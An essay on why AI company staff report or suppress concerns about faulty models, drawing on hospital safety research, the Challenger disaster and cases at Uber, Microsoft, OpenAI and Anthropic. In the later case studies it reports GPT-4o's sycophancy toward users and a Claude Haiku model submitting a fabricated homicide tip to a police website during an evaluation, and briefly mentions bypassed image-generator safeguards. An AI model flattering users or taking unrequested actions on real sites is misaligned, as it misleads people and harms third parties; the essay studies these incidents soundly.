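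People may stop feeling responsible for things they can't change because the feeling is unpleasant and seems pointless. *I feel I have no voice* links disengagement to silence among workers who don't expect anything to change. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees described something similar about money. People with dependants or medical conditions have a reason to stay silent, but he said they can also talk themselves into believing that they have no real choice.

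This makes the two causes hard to separate in a survey. Suppose the invented engineer from earlier, who had a 12% chance of reporting a problem, gets a new manager who ignores every objection. The engineer becomes half as likely to think a report is worthwhile, so the chance of a report falls to 6%. If, after a year of this, the engineer also becomes half as likely to feel responsible, the chance falls to 3%. A researcher who surveyed the engineer then would probably find that they didn't feel responsible and might recommend ethics training, even though the manager had caused the whole decline.

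Following the same people over time would give better evidence. Researchers could survey engineers on employer-dependent visas before and after they obtain permanent residence. Permanent residence removes one large risk of speaking up without changing their job descriptions. If the engineers then reported more problems but felt no more responsible, fear had probably been holding them back. If they also felt more responsible, the visa had caused some of what had looked like a lack of conscience.

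## Which features of a company encourage or suppress reports?

Companies decide who hears about a problem, who can delay a release, and what happens to people who admit mistakes. Engineers also learn from these decisions what their job includes. If a manager thanks a tester for reporting a bad result, the rest of the team will probably come to see reporting as ordinary work, but probably not if the tester then misses a promotion.

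### Psychological safety and the number of reports

The idea of psychological safety, the belief that a team won't punish people for speaking up, grew partly out of a hospital study with an unexpected result. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) tested whether better-led hospital units made fewer drug errors. Over six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

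The units with better ratings had more errors. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and correlated with how well the nurse manager coached staff (0.74). Edmondson concluded that staff in the well-led units were probably more willing to reveal their mistakes. Two other results support this. Errors known only because staff volunteered them correlated more strongly with coaching (0.79) than errors that investigators also found in the charts (0.31). A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception.

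Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that the study couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed. Open units may also make fewer mistakes. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* reviews six later studies of medication errors, four of which linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. Those four relied on nurses' accounts or incident records, so they counted only the errors that staff disclosed. If nurses in the worse units hid more errors, the true difference between units was larger than it appeared.

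A manager who judges teams by how many problems they report can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose one team reports 10% of the 40 faults in its model, while another reports 60% of the 30 faults in its model. The manager sees 4 reports from the first team and 18 from the second, and may decide that the second needs stricter supervision. If stricter supervision makes its members afraid to report problems, reports will fall and the manager will think the supervision worked.

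To do better, the manager needs a second way of finding faults. If outside testers find 20 faults in the second team's model, and the team had already reported 12 of them, the team is probably reporting about 60% of the model's faults. Since the team made 18 reports, the estimated total is about 30 faults. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious faults and miss the same obscure ones. The method also can't distinguish a fault that the team hid from one it never noticed.

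Psychological safety also affects what people think a serious mistake requires of them. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) quotes a nurse who saw the danger of the drugs as a reason to speak up. The nurse said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". In another unit of the same hospital, a nurse said of people who made mistakes, "You get put on trial!", which gave staff there a reason to hide them.

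In the 1999 paper, Edmondson then tested the idea on 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, which included asking for help and talking about errors. A team's confidence in its own abilities made no difference once she had accounted for safety. Psychological safety is also different from closeness, since members of a close team may be reluctant to disagree. A company-wide survey could easily miss a team in which nobody dares to speak, because the average across all teams can still be good.

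Google, which develops AI models, studied its own teams in a project called Aristotle and found that psychological safety mattered more to their effectiveness than any other factor it examined. This is encouraging, but the finding concerns effectiveness rather than reporting, and no published study seems to have tested whether AI engineers on psychologically safer teams report more of the faults they find.

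People who feel safe may still fix a problem and tell nobody. Anita Tucker, a researcher in operations management, led a study of nurses at nine hospitals with a reputation for good nursing. The nurses ran into a problem, such as missing supplies, about once an hour. They dealt with 93% of these problems by a quick fix, like taking what they needed from the next unit. In the other 7%, they tried to address the cause or tell someone who might. The nurses were skilled and dedicated, but their hospitals expected good nurses to cope on their own. An engineer at an AI company that admires independent problem-solving could similarly patch the three wrong doses and never mention them.

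### How a known fault becomes normal

An engineer may also not report a fault because they no longer see it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings in one of its joints had failed to seal.

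Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known since 1981 that gas sometimes damaged the rings, although the design allowed for no damage. But the shuttles kept returning safely, so the engineers studied the damage, worked out how much seemed tolerable, and accepted later damage within those limits. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) summarises Vaughan's conclusion that people at NASA developed their risk procedures responsibly and rationally, and that over time these procedures made the shuttle vulnerable. Engineers and managers could "carry on as if nothing was wrong" because they had agreed on what was normal.

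After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, found soot beyond the first seal and suspected that cold had stiffened the rubber. That July he warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew. On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues advised NASA not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then approved the launch.

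Boisjoly later told the presidential commission on the accident that engineers normally had to show that it was safe to launch, but that evening they had to prove that it wasn't. He couldn't put a number on his concern when managers asked him to.

The same reversal could decide what happens to the chat model. Suppose the company will tolerate wrong doses in at most 1% of answers. A test of only 200 answers is too small to prove whether the model meets that limit. If the developers have to show that the model is safe, the company must delay it and run more tests, but if the tester has to show that it is unsafe, the company can release it on schedule. An engineer who expects to have to prove that the model is unsafe may decide that three wrong answers aren't worth mentioning.

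A team could also come to accept a model's faults over several releases. One version might give a wrong dose in 1 of 200 answers and draw no complaints, the next might give 2, and the third might give 3. If the team compares each version only with the one before, 3 looks like a small change from a result that everyone accepted. The company could guard against this by writing down, before testing, which results would stop a release. If the list included "any dose ten times too high", a tester who saw such a dose would only have to point it out.

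Metcalf and colleagues argued in 2019 that technology companies were in some ways worse placed than NASA, which had at least defined the losses it considered intolerable. Several AI developers have since published safety frameworks, though these may not cover errors such as a wrong dose of a common medicine. The comparison with Challenger also remains only an analogy, because Vaughan reconstructed years of NASA's decisions from its records, and no outside researcher appears to have done the same with an AI company's releases.

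### Does a specialist team give engineers someone to tell?

Many companies have appointed people to deal with concerns about their products. Metcalf and colleagues call them "ethics owners", because in corporate usage the "owner" of a project coordinates it across the company without being solely responsible for it. The researchers interviewed 17 people at large technology companies, most of them ethics owners. Many struggled to say how their company defined ethics or where in the hierarchy responsibility for it belonged. They had to compete with legal, policy, safety and product teams for the same responsibilities.

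Ethics owners also had to work within the company's idea of success. A senior leader told Metcalf and colleagues that people would skip any process that looked like a roadblock and added no value, because nothing forced them to follow it. Companies sometimes treated engineers as the best judges of whether a possible harm was realistic, which left the engineers free to dismiss it. A company that relies on training and checklists to help individuals make good choices can blame an individual when something goes wrong.

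Four years later, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that ethics workers lacked authority and support from leaders more than they lacked goodwill from product teams. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. These workers described product teams as generally agreeable, but leaders rewarded launches and growth, and few ethics workers could require a change before a release. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch.

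Product teams often consulted the ethics specialists only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Some teams tried to pass all the ethics work to the specialists, even though the teams understood the model better. Specialists therefore relied on persuasion and personal contacts, but frequent reorganisations broke up those contacts. One intern had three bosses in three months. An engineer who knew whom to tell about a problem might find a few months later that the person had moved and nobody had taken over the work.

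Specialists also took on much of the personal risk. One of them, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left after realising that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would effectively have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Other participants said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak. Engineers who see this learn that even people whose job is to raise problems can suffer for doing it.

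Some potential reporters don't know that such a team exists. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it shows why a company shouldn't assume that its staff know whom to tell. The researchers also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said the company was "well-managed", so such issues "rarely surface", but academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The director seems to have treated a lack of reports as a sign that all was well, a mistake Edmondson warned against in her hospital study.

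Engineers who know about a specialist team may leave the problem to it. In *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024), a researcher on an industrial AI project said ethics wasn't his job because "we have people that do that". Others, including one of his teammates, thought separating ethics from everyone else's work was a serious problem.

A specialist team can make reporting more useful while making engineers feel less responsible for it. The invented engineer from earlier had a 12% chance of reporting the wrong doses, assuming a 50% chance of feeling responsible and a 50% chance of thinking a report worthwhile. Suppose a strong safety team raises the chance of thinking a report worthwhile to 80% but lowers the chance of feeling responsible to 30%. The chance of a report is still about 12%. If the team has no power, it lowers felt responsibility by the same amount without making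 a report seem more worthwhile, and the chance of a report falls to about 7%. A company could avoid some of this loss by telling engineers that the safety team decides what to do about problems but depends on them to find and report them.

None of these researchers compared reporting before and after a company created such a team. Rakova, Yang and colleagues came closest to asking about structure directly in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). They interviewed practitioners at major companies about which arrangements helped or hindered responsible AI work, what better arrangements would look like, and how companies could adopt them. But they were studying how well responsible AI work went overall, and a team can run good training courses even if it hears about few faults.

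### Which concerns count?

Companies also teach engineers which concerns count as legitimate. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) draws on 75 interviews with technologists and finds that people took ethical claims more seriously when numbers or an outside authority supported them. One engineer disliked model cards because two people might fill them in differently. His team was automating them, and he wasn't sure a person needed to answer the cards' questions.

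Another participant worked on virtual reality and was the only woman of colour on her team. The software showed users a pair of white hands, and she asked for other skin colours and for a version that people with one hand could use. She cited research showing that diversity helps products, and then explained how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. Someone told her that nobody had asked for these features. The team eventually made the hands grey. She had reported a real problem, but her experience of it didn't count as evidence because she wasn't a paying customer.

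Numbers help managers compare problems and let other people check claims. The tester's count of 3 errors in 200 is more useful than a vague feeling that the model is bad at medicine. But a score of 98.5% doesn't show how serious the errors are, because a dose that is slightly too high lowers it as much as one that is ten times too high. If an automated form has room only for the score, the tester might fill it in correctly and believe they have reported the problem.

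Widder, Dabbish and colleagues studied "license to critique", their term for how teams decide which concerns people may raise. They recruited 16 people from three teams at technology companies and one group of activists, all of which already discussed AI ethics. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately about how the game differed from discussions at work.

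People at the companies often described concerns as in or out of "scope". Calling a concern out of scope means that the team shouldn't discuss it, even if it is true. One participant said that engineers sometimes dismissed a problem as an "edge case" that would never happen. Another said that when someone raised the climate effects of large language models, colleagues replied that the company had told them to use these models. A woman whom others had called too negative was trying to voice disagreement only about the things she felt most strongly about.

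An engineer on such a team might easily call a tenfold dose in one of 200 answers an edge case. Official checklists could make this worse if people assume that anything missing from the list doesn't matter. But earlier research that Widder and colleagues cite found that workers who feared a reputation as troublemakers could raise a fairness problem more easily if it was on a checklist. A checklist that included dangerous medical answers would let the tester present the wrong doses as part of a routine task.

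How people label a problem may affect how far it gets. One participant said that an ethical problem became a product question if it was big enough. Some of the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' interviews therefore avoided words such as "fairness" and offered to help make a better product. This tactic is sensible for the wrong doses, which plainly make the product worse, but it works less well when a product does exactly what the company wants and still harms people.

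Who was in the room also affected how freely people spoke. Some participants felt freer to speak during the game because their manager wasn't there and nothing they said would affect their pay. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company disagreed with her, she might assume she was wrong. But the one team that played with its manager present said nobody held back. That team's job was to review products for ethical problems, so its members were used to raising them and were allowed to.

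During the game, a card reading "Random Crashes" prompted one man to say he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told his teammates, although they worked on physical machines and often discussed safety. The game made it easier to talk, but participants doubted that this would carry over to real projects. One said people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own work. Widder and colleagues concluded that such games are unlikely to change products directly, though they may help people find colleagues who share their concerns. The 12 company participants had all discussed AI ethics before and agreed to take part, so other teams may be less open.

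University researchers can have similar trouble even without a product launch. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two focus groups held in 2024 with 13 people who build medical AI at five US universities. Most had learned about ethics informally, from papers, social media or supervisors. One, who had started to think seriously about ethics only when journal reviewers objected to a manuscript, said of their lack of training, "I don't even know what the problems are".

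Another participant focused on accuracy rather than ethics. This developer would probably notice a wrong dose, because it is inaccurate, but might see it as something to fix in the next version rather than a reason to warn anyone. Several participants had asked their university's ethics board for guidance and come away more confused. They wanted clearer guidelines, a checklist, an ethics board member who understood AI, and a bioethicist on the research team. These requests are mostly about knowing what to look for and whom to ask. Fantus and colleagues didn't test whether any of them would help. Seven of the 13 participants were graduate students or research assistants, who may have less authority than company engineers.

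### Designs from aviation and software

Other industries have tried to make reporting safer and more useful. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain ridge near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about altitude, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. That airline had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

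The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots didn't trust the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for breaking a rule by accident. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot can't use it within five years of another violation.

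For a pilot, confessing to a mistake becomes a way to limit the damage to their career. The same arrangement could help an AI engineer who chose the faulty training data and fears blame for it. But copying it would raise some difficulties:

- The FAA's promise protects pilots from a regulator. AI engineers mostly fear their employer, so the employer would have to make the promise and engineers would have to believe it.
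- Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, whereas perhaps only one person at the company ran those 200 prompts. Removing the tester's name from the report wouldn't hide who sent it.
- A confidential system is good at finding patterns over months, but the tester needs someone to act within nine days.

Public databases of AI incidents mostly record events that have already become public. No one appears to have published a trial of confidential near-miss reporting, with a promise of limited immunity, inside an AI company. Some laws now require AI developers to provide internal channels for concerns, but these are much weaker if engineers don't trust the people who read the reports.

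Software companies often hold blameless reviews after a failure. The people involved write down what happened and what each of them knew at the time, and they look for changes to the process instead of a person to punish. Etsy and Google have both described using such reviews after outages. An engineer who has seen one may conclude that explaining a mistake is part of the job. A tester who approved an earlier version of the chat model without noticing its dosing errors would then have less reason to hide them.

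People who expect no blame may become careless, so most versions of the method protect honest mistakes but not recklessness or deliberate concealment. The evidence that blame suppresses reports is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In Edmondson's hospital study, units where staff felt that colleagues didn't hold mistakes against them tended to reveal more errors, but with only eight units the correlation of 0.44 wasn't statistically significant. Google, which develops AI models, uses blameless reviews, but its published accounts don't compare how many faults people report with and without them. These reviews also normally begin after something has gone wrong, which is too late to protect the first person harmed.

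A company could instead name one person who must hear about serious faults and can delay a release. Engineers would then know whom to tell and that telling them could make a difference. A few of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described a similar process at their companies, where every product team had to complete an impact assessment early on and a committee had to approve any sensitive use. Participants usually liked this process, but most worked somewhere without one, and the researchers had no data on whether it led to more reports.

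This would be fairly easy to test. A company could plant the same known faults in the models that 40 teams are testing, give 20 teams a named owner, and count how many faults in each group reach someone who can delay a release. The researchers would know how many faults there were, so they would avoid the problem Edmondson had with the hospital errors.

Much would depend on who the owner is. A release manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to find the tester's evidence unconvincing. A junior ethics specialist, like Dave, would have the duty to stop a launch but not the authority. Even a senior engineer who has that authority can give way, as Thiokol's head of engineering did after first refusing the Challenger launch.

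## What happened when AI staff warned their companies about particular models?

Staff at Uber, Microsoft and OpenAI told their employers that something seemed wrong with a particular AI system, and each warning reached people who could have acted on it. Five days after the warning at Uber, one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Microsoft kept its product available, and OpenAI released its model, then withdrew it within days. A fourth case, at Anthropic in 2026, has an unusually exact timeline but involves a problem that apparently went unnoticed for ten weeks.

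### Uber's self-driving cars

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving vehicle division, emailed executives about the safety of the company's test cars. Five days later one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. The news site The Information published the email that December and, according to Fortune (2018), verified its claims with current and former Uber employees.

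Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He blamed both the technology and the operators, the employees who sat behind the wheel to take over when necessary. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reports that he complained that accidents had damaged a car roughly every two days in the previous month. He wrote that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". Smart Cities Dive reports that, according to Miller, operators had to take control every one to three miles. He also wrote that Uber had not promptly investigated several accidents, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk.

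On these figures, operators took over 5,000 to 15,000 times for every collision. Many of those takeovers probably didn't prevent a crash, but Uber was relying heavily on people whom Miller considered poorly trained.

It isn't clear how much responsibility Miller had for the cars. SiliconANGLE places him in the group that ran the tests, while MyJoyOnline describes him as operations manager for Uber's self-driving trucks. If he only ran the truck tests, he was warning about vehicles that other people were responsible for, and had no mistake of his own to hide. There is little in the press coverage about whether he saw the warning as his duty, but he wrote that the division needed to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety", which makes safety everyone's responsibility. He also had less to lose than most employees, because he was about to leave for another job.

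Gizmodo Australia lists the recipients as Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving division, Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. Uber had recently begun to let operators work alone, and Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). The operator in Tempe may have been watching a television programme when the car hit Herzberg. A second operator might have been watching the road, though nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

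*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports that Uber halted its tests after the fatal crash. When the email became public nine months later, the company said that its team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road". Five days is little time to hire and train more operators, so the crash doesn't prove that the executives had ignored Miller. But Uber could have suspended the tests while it looked into his claims.

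### Microsoft's Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The product ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model. In early December, Jones found a way around some of the safeguards against harmful images. Further tests convinced him that the model had wider problems. For example, when given only the prompt "car accident", it produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. He eventually collected more than 200 worrying images.

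Testing Copilot Designer wasn't Jones's job. He worked on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, according to ABC17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, and tested the image generator in his free time, according to Market Realist, which was relaying a CNBC report. He still wrote about the testing as his responsibility. In Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a collection of his letters and posts, he quotes Microsoft's chief executive, "we have to act", and writes that, as a parent who had raised a child, he was worried by images of teenagers with assault rifles. He also argued that Microsoft should disclose the risks without waiting for a law to require it.

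Jones told more and more people over about three months:

- **Early December 2023.** He reported the gap in the safeguards to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI himself. He did.
- **14 December.** He published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3, and then told Microsoft about it. His manager said that the legal department wanted the letter deleted immediately and would explain why by email. Jones deleted it, but says the explanation never came.
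- **30 January 2024.** He wrote to three members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State, and later met staff of a Senate committee.
- **14 February.** He published a post on a Microsoft discussion channel that senior leaders used, asking the company to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily. It received more than 70,000 views.
- **6 March.** He wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

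During this period he also reported problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and met the senior managers in charge of the product. When they wouldn't withdraw it, he suggested adding warnings and changing its Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He wrote that Microsoft had done neither by 6 March.

Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended he use its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones had used them and thought they were confusing and immature. He said the Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded them to five people, and that it gave him no tracking number or date by which to expect an answer. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not pass reports about the product to the product team.

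If that is right, an engineer could report a problem through the proper channel and wrongly believe that the right people knew about it. But Jones also spoke to those people directly, so the weak channel can't fully explain why they didn't change the product.

The companies disputed part of Jones's evidence. OpenAI said it had investigated the technique he reported in December and found that it did not get past the company's safety systems. The images are harder to dispute because CNBC repeated his tests and got similar results. Within days of CNBC's coverage, Microsoft began blocking some of the prompts he had complained about, including "pro choice". The FTC confirmed it had received his letter but wouldn't comment further.

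### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Jones had to work out for himself how to reach the people in charge, but expert testers at OpenAI had a role in the release process. Before each new version of a model comes out, they talk to it and judge whether it behaves as the company intends. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks".

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers tried an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered much of ChatGPT, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The model turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own review of what went wrong, doesn't quote any of the testers, so it is unclear how responsible they felt, how firmly they raised their concerns, or whether anyone asked for a delay.

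None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The automated tests it did have looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to release it.

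OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. An engineer who had tested only one change might have had nothing to report, so it mattered that some people were judging the finished model.

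OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and accepted that interpreting user feedback correctly was its own responsibility. On the day the review came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). In the decision-makers' defense, Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of other signals to consider. A company that stopped every release that felt slightly wrong to somebody might release very little. Judging whether the decision was reasonable at the time would require knowing how often the testers had felt the same way about a model that turned out to be fine, and OpenAI hasn't published that.

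In the review, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and user trials looked good. It had previously used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. Under the new policy, an engineer who found that a chat model had invented a drug dose could point to a written rule that such a fault may block a release. But OpenAI published these promises a week after the failed update, too early to know whether it would keep them the next time a tester's doubts conflicted with good scores.

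### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated process in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip saying that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description", though the site gave no description.

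Anthropic discovered the fake tip on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also described other cases in which its models had misused real websites. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

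Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to call the police, a total of 81 days. It says it informed the department once its technical review was complete, though Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report dates this to 8 October. Anthropic could have sent a provisional warning sooner. Waiting did little damage because the police website had already marked the tip as spam and no investigator had seen it, but Anthropic may not have known that.

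The 72-day delay seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't noticed the false tip. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic began reviewing records of its models' tests in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and looking for the most serious incidents first. It searched later for milder incidents in tests where the models could reach the internet. This order was sensible, but it left the false tip unread for weeks.

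An employee might have seen the record in July and kept quiet, but nothing in the public accounts suggests this. An automated process can produce more text than anyone reads. In Latané and Darley's terms, the failure came at the first step, noticing the problem. Making engineers feel more responsible would have done little about a record nobody opened.

Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the tip, added a check to future tests, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its monitoring worked. It said Claude appeared to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

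### Did role, evidence or timing decide the outcome?

The table compares the three cases in which staff gave a warning.

| Case | Was it their job? | What evidence did they have? | When did they warn the company? | When did the company act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's cars | At least partly | Counts of accidents and takeovers | During testing, five days before a death | After the death |
| Copilot Designer | No | More than 200 images, and prompts that anyone could try | After the release | After press coverage |
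| GPT-4o update | Yes | An impression that the model was "off" | Before the release | After users had the model for a few days |

Unlike Jones, the testers at OpenAI were assigned to report problems, and their views reached the decision-makers without a three-month campaign. That fits the laboratory finding, described earlier, that people tend to ignore bad news about a project from someone whose role doesn't include reporting it. But the testers didn't prevent the release either, so decision-makers can hear a warning from someone assigned to give it and still not act on it.

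OpenAI's account suggests that numbers would have helped its testers, and other technology workers have found that colleagues take numbers more seriously. Miller's email, however, was full of numbers. Jones's images proved that Copilot Designer could produce offensive pictures from innocent prompts, but 200 examples don't show how often it did so without the total number of pictures he generated. The engineer with three wrong doses in 200 answers has both a rate and an example that anyone can check, which is better evidence than any of these people had.

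An early warning wasn't enough either. OpenAI heard from its testers while it could still cancel the release at little cost, and went ahead.

So each of these advantages was present in at least one case where the warning failed. They may still matter a great deal, but three failures can't show how much without a success to compare them with.

How much the companies were asked to do might explain more, though not everything. Putting a second operator in every car would have required many more operators, and withdrawing Copilot Designer would have meant giving up a product that Microsoft was advertising during the Super Bowl. But changing an app's age rating takes little work, and by Jones's account Microsoft wouldn't do that either, perhaps because it was reluctant to contradict its slogan, "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device."

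All three companies acted only after an outside event, whether a death, a news report or complaints from users. But the public would probably never have heard of these warnings if the companies had acted on them at once, so the three cases don't show that AI companies generally ignore their staff until outsiders force them to listen.

### Why successful reports rarely become public

Successful reports are much harder to find than cases that end in an open dispute, such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. When a report works, there is often no accident, angry employee or leaked document. If Uber had put second operators back in its cars on 14 March 2018, Herzberg might have crossed the street safely, and no newspaper would have published Miller's email. The case of the engineer who got an error in a crane simulation fixed came to light only because researchers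 happened to interview him about his past concerns.

Public cases therefore can't show how often reporting succeeds. Suppose staff at AI companies make 1,000 serious reports in a year, 24 of them become public, and the company ignored the report in 20 of those 24 cases. The table gives two invented situations that would both produce this result.

| | Companies act on most reports | Companies ignore most reports |
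|---|---|---|
| Reports that the company acts on | 800 | 200 |
| Share of these that become public | 0.5% | 2% |
| Reports that the company ignores | 200 | 800 |
| Share of these that become public | 10% | 2.5% |
| Public successes | 4 | 4 |
| Public failures | 20 | 20 |

A newspaper reader would see companies ignoring 83% of reports in both situations, even though they actually ignore 20% in one and 80% in the other. Collecting more public cases wouldn't help, because the reader would still need to know how much more likely an ignored report is to become public than one the company acted on, and nobody has measured that for AI companies.

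Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was. Miller's email is striking because a death followed in Tempe within the week. His bosses had to read it without knowing that would happen, and they may have received other alarming emails that month about things that never went wrong. Hindsight has the same effect on the concerns of the testers who thought GPT-4o felt off.

Engineers who say nothing appear in the record only if an investigation later finds out what they knew. The people who speak up and are recorded may be unusual. Jones was senior, kept careful records and was willing to write to Congress, and Miller already had another job. A junior contractor who sent one cautious message and gave up would leave little for a journalist to find.

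Companies' own disclosures are selective in a different way, because the company chooses what to publish. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of records reviewed, or the share of tests in which the models misbehaved. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, called Anthropic's voluntary disclosure of the incidents encouraging but said it underscored the need for outside verification.

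Companies could solve much of this problem by publishing how many concerns staff raised about models each year, how many led to a change, and how long the decisions took. An outside auditor would have to check these figures and also look for unreported faults, because a low count could mislead, as with Edmondson's hospital units.

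## Why do some AI employees go outside the company, and what does the law protect?

AI employees who take a concern beyond their managers often describe it as a duty, but the kind of duty varies. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable to the public. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, gave a narrower reason, "Talking to METR was my job," for his conversations with that outside evaluator.

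The thirteen claimed a moral responsibility, while Korbak claimed a role responsibility. An engineer can more easily defend a role responsibility to an employer, unless the employer disagrees about what the role was. A moral responsibility doesn't depend on the employer's view, but the law protects only some of the people who act on one.

### A research paper at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google. In 2020 she and several colleagues, with researchers at the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. They discussed the models' energy use, the bias in their training text, and how easily people mistake fluent output for understanding. They were questioning a technology in which Google was investing heavily and which it already used in its search engine, rather than reporting a fault in a particular product.

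Google required its researchers to get approval before publishing. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She said that unless Google told her who had objected and why, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru said that Google had fired her. More than two thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest.

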